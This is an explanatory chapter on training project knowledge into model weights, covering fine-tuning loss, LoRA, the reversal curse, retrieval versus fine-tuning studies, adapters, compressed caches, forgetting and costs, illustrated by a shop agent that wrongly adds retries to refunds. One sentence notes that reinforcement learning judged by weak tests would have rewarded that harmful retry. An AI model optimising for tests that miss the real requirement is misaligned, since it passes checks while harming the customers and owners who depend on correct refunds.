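At the shop, an agent that doesn't add retries to refunds because a note prohibits them has only remembered a rule. A better test of whether it learned the reason for the rule would be to ask it to make supplier payments more reliable. An agent that had learned the reason would check whether the payment company recognises repeated supplier payments before adding a retry. If it had learned only the rule, it might add the retry because no note prohibits it, or stop retrying everything, including customer charges, which are safe to retry.

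## Can a project be trained into a model's weights?

A note helps only after the harness loads it into the context window, and agents often pick the wrong note. If the knowledge were in the model's weights, the shop's agent would have it before reading anything. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts it as continual learning whether an agent uses experience to update its weights, the information its harness keeps, or both. Updating the weights requires fine-tuning, which is further training on new material.

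### What training changes

The simplest method uses a project's files as they are. A program joins them into one long text, cuts it into blocks, and has the model predict each token from the earlier ones in its block. For a block of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −[ln P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + ln P(*t*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂) + … + ln P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)]

Each P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the shop's settings file has the line `refund_retries = 0`, and the model gives "0" a probability of only 5%. That token adds 3.0 to the loss. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total loss. If the probability of "0" eventually rises to 90%, the token adds only 0.1.

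Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, called an adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix *W*, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, and the model then uses

*W*′ = *W* + (α / *r*) × *B* × *A*.

The rank *r* is the number of rows in *A* and columns in *B*, and α is a fixed scaling number. If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, *A* and *B* together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. A company could keep one adapter per project and swap them as needed.

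A team can also train a model on records of finished tasks, which show an agent searching, editing and running tests. These records contain at least some of the investigation that Dave thought never reaches language models.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSWE, a coding agent, learned with verified task completion as its only reward. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes how to turn a repository into practice material. The agent rebuilds the whole project from a written specification, and an automatic verifier scores the result between 0 and 1.

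This feedback is only as good as the tests. At the shop, it would have rewarded the model for adding the retry.

### Why stored text can be hard to use

A model can memorise a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. In the best-known example, now dated, *The Reversal Curse* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on descriptions of invented people. Given a description, one small model gave the right name 99.9% of the time when training had put the description first, but never when training had put the name first. When the statement linking the name and description was in the context window instead, nearly every GPT-3 model scored 100% in both directions.

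The loss helps explain this. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A but doesn't directly raise the probability of A after B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues got far better results on reversed questions by also training on reversed text. Paraphrasing alone doesn't help, according to *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025), presumably because most paraphrases keep the original order.

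*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) more carefully compares putting training material in Gemini 1.5 Flash's context window with fine-tuning the model on it. The material consisted of invented facts, many of them with nonsense words, so the model couldn't already know them. For example, from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it had to conclude that all troff are yomp.

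Fine-tuned models scored almost zero on reversed facts about fictional celebrities, while models given the facts in context scored almost perfectly. Models with the facts in context were also much better at combining two facts. The gap was smaller on a richer set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, where fine-tuned models got some reversals right. When the training material stated only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest, putting the material in context hardly helped.

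The researchers then had a model read the training material and write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that linked different documents. Fine-tuning on this larger collection worked much better, and in many cases beat having the original material in context. But the new text can contain only what the model could infer while writing it. At the shop, the model writing the new text would have to connect the settings entry with the page about reversals before fine-tuning could teach that connection.

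Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations old, but small newer experiments show a similar gap. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained models on the names and parameters of 67 functions and other elements of a software library. The final loss was 0.33 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 72% for the right token. Yet a model with four billion weights correctly answered only 2.7% of questions such as which parameter comes second. Some of these failures may have occurred because the models had little training in following instructions.

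### Training on files and training on practice

The clearest company result comes from Tencent, where Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, used more than 160,000 C++ files from the department that runs WeChat. They either trained six small open models on 120,000 of the files or let the models retrieve code from that same set. Each test then gave a model 20 lines from a file outside the set and required it to predict the next line exactly.

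| Method | Correct lines, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Original model | 24.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 44.2% |
| Keyword retrieval (BM25) | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning and keyword retrieval | 57.4% |

Retrieval also kept improving as the codebase grew. Going from 90,000 to 120,000 files added 2.3 percentage points for keyword retrieval but only 0.35 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was faster, though, because adding five retrieved pieces of code made the prompt about ten times as long and cut processing from 4,031 to 874 tokens per second.

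This test favours both methods. Training on files teaches a model to predict the next line, and a large codebase often has a near copy for retrieval to find. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models the harder task of writing whole functions for projects built on recent software frameworks. Training on the frameworks' code and documentation didn't help. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 7.5% of the functions right before training and 6.5% afterwards, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Full fine-tuning did raise its score on multiple-choice questions from 19.6% to 29.7%, although these questions covered other frameworks.

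Retrieval did no better on the coding tasks, at 7.4%. After the researchers trained the model on pairs of requirements and solutions made from the frameworks' code, it scored 8.9%. The benchmark has only 131 functions, so differences this small amount to a few of them. Claude Code scored 34.2%, far better than any of these methods. Its model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.1% when it couldn't search the files or run code.

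More practice gave better results. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) chose two libraries that their models didn't know. Each model wrote exercises from the documentation, starting with a few functions and then combining earlier exercises into harder ones. The researchers discarded solutions that failed to run or didn't meet the exercise's requirements, and trained adapters on 6,000 exercises for one library and 20,000 for the other. The table shows how often a single attempt at a new task succeeded.

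| Model | Library | No help | Exact documentation in the prompt | After training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | ndonnx | 20.4% | 38.1% | 48.2% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | numba-cuda | 10.6% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | ndonnx | 23.4% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | numba-cuda | 16.0% | 25.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ndonnx | 15.9% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
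| Llama 3.1 8B | numba-cuda | 8.1% | 13.1% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

In five of the six cases, training helped more than a description of exactly the functions the task needed. In one failure, DeepSeek-Coder had read that a multiplication function requires the library's own type of array and how to make one, but it still passed in the raw input. This resembles the experiment with unfamiliar programming languages, where a written strategy barely helped weaker agents. But a coding agent could run its program, see the error and correct it, so a strong agent would probably gain less from this training.

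*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on practice runs from a single repository. The method needs no tests, so it could work on almost any private codebase.

1. A larger "teacher" model gets a randomly chosen function and a vague claim that it has a certain kind of bug. The teacher changes the code and then describes its change as a pull request.
2. The teacher starts again from the original code and tries to reproduce the change from the description alone.
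3. A script measures what share of the first patch's lines also appear in the second.

For each repository, the researchers trained a model with 32 billion weights on 8,000 such runs, which cost about $1,300. The Django model solved 52.2% of the Django problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.2% for its larger teacher. The SymPy model also did slightly better than the teacher (51.1% against 48.9%), but the Sphinx model did worse (37.1% against 43.5%). A model trained on twice as many runs from other repositories didn't match the teacher on Django.

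Shen and colleagues conclude that the model had stored knowledge of the repository in its weights. That is plausible, but the model may have learned useful habits more than facts. In a separate test on many repositories, runs that reproduced none of the original change were as useful for training as perfect ones. These runs could still teach a model how to search and edit, but they would be a poor source of rules about which changes are acceptable. The model's lead over its teacher on Django is also within the normal variation between runs.

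### When the code changes

An adapter describes the code as it was during training. In *Code2LoRA*, Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid retraining an adapter for every project and every change. They trained a second network that turns a repository into an adapter in one step, and another version that updates the adapter after each commit. A model with 1.5 billion weights then had to fill in the expected result of a test. The table covers repositories not used in training.

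| Method | Tests from one snapshot | Tests from the commit history |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.7% | 31.5% |
| Embedding search | 47.6% | 36.8% |
| One adapter for all repositories | 47.4% | 55.1% |
| Adapter generated from a snapshot | 63.8% | 55.7% |
| Adapter updated after each commit | Not tested | 60.3% |

The two columns give different estimates of how much knowledge of the particular repository matters. On the snapshot, the generated adapter beat the shared one by 16 points. On the commit history, the shared adapter gained almost 24 points over the original model without any information about the test repositories, so most of that improvement must come from learning the task. Updating the adapter added another five points, which is better evidence that current knowledge of a repository helps.

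This method seems unsuitable for rare rules because it condenses the whole repository into 2,048 numbers before producing an adapter. Those numbers may capture a project's general style, but they are unlikely to preserve one exception about refunds.

Changes to public libraries cause the same problem on a larger scale. *CODESYNC* (2025) tested models on 3,300 cases based on real library updates and found that they struggled even after researchers applied methods for updating their knowledge. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training can instead help a model use current documentation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tasks involving some new library functions, then tested it on 348 tasks involving different new functions. Fine-tuning raised its success rate from 71.3% to 82.8% when it had documentation, but only from 0.3% to 2.3% when it didn't.

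Training had not covered the functions in the test, so the 2.3% doesn't show that weights cannot hold facts about a function. But the gain with documentation shows that the model had learned a skill it could apply to unfamiliar functions. *ReCode* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Without such training, a model may ignore an update in its prompt because its weights still bias it toward the old version, much as models kept adding when "+" meant subtraction.

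The type of documentation matters too. Without fine-tuning, the model solved 67.2% of Liu and colleagues' full set of tasks when given usage examples, 50.0% when given the function's source code, and only 3.2% when given a description of how the function works. For functions whose parameters had changed, adding the new parameter list to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4%.

### A trained substitute for the text

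A harness can save the keys and values that attention computes for a text, but these take up a lot of memory. Another method, described in *Cartridges* (2025), replaces them with a much smaller set of trained numbers, without training the weights or an adapter. A model first writes questions and answers about the text. Training then adjusts these numbers until the model's predictions match those it makes with the text in its context window.

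The result performed as well as having the full text in context and used 38.6 times less memory. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) gives a typical compression of 10 to 100 times, so a million-token codebase would take up the space of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. *Cartridges* also reports that several of these sets can work together without retraining, so a team might keep one for each part of a codebase and rebuild only those whose files have changed. But the method imitates a model that has the full text in context. If that model would fail to detect the missing retry, the trained substitute probably would too.

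### Forgetting, deleting and paying

New training can damage what a model already knows, which researchers in 1989 called catastrophic interference. After fine-tuning on Tencent's C++ code, the six models' average score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, fell from 44.7% to 34.0%. Zhang and colleagues' training did less harm, lowering Qwen's score on the same test by at most 1.4 points and DeepSeek-Coder's by at most 6.1. Retrieval can also interfere with unrelated work. Irrelevant library documentation lowered Qwen's score by as much as 27 points, though a harness can remove documentation from the prompt immediately.

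Keeping weights up to date takes time. Training one of the seven-billion-weight models on Tencent's files took 23 hours on eight graphics processors, so a daily update would occupy them almost all day. Training on one codebase after another may also lower a model's success rate. In *KOCO-BENCH*, one model's rate fell from 7.1% to 3.6% after further training on a framework from a different field, although this is again a difference of only a few functions.

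An outdated fact is harder to remove from a model's weights than from a team's notes, where someone can delete the line, because each training step changes many weights and each weight reflects many texts. The most reliable way to remove it is to train again from a copy of the model that never had the fact. Switching off an adapter also works, but it removes everything else the adapter learned. None of these studies measured how well a single fact can be removed from a project's adapter.

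Confidential facts are even harder to handle this way. OpenAI's data agent can check whether a user may open a table, but weights contain no such check. If the shop trained an adapter on its contracts, anyone using the adapter might be able to extract the contract terms. The shop could train separate adapters for staff with different permissions, but would then have to maintain them all.

A company also needs access to the weights. For a closed model, only the owner can change them or offer adapter training as a service, and Shen and colleagues consider such services often impractical or too expensive for large-scale use. Most of the experiments here therefore used small open models. Such a model may be the right choice for a company like Tencent, whose privacy rules prevent it from using commercial coding tools. Other companies may gain more from a better general model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash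 solved 73% of SWE-bench Verified in the memory experiments without project training, while Shen and colleagues' specialised model solved 52.2% of the Django problems. The comparison is rough because the harnesses and the sets of problems differed.

### What belongs in the weights?

Suppose that $1,300 of training saves 10,000 tokens of stored prompt in every request. At Claude Fable 5's launch prices, this saves one cent per request, so the training pays for itself after 130,000 requests, or 2,600 tasks of 50 requests each. If the code changes enough to require new training every month, the team must run that many tasks every month to break even. With an open model that costs less to run, the team would need even more tasks.

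Training therefore makes most sense for knowledge that many tasks use and that rarely changes, such as how to call a company's own library. It is also useful for tools that complete code as a programmer types, where a long prompt would cause delays. The context window is better for facts that change and for conclusions that depend on several files. Notes are better for rare or confidential rules, because people can read, correct and delete them. The best results at Tencent came from combining training with retrieval, though, and Zhang and colleagues' models did best with both training and exact documentation.

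Training on raw files would be a particularly bad way to teach the refund rule. Most of the examples would be functions that retry, so training could strengthen the habit that misled the shop's agent.
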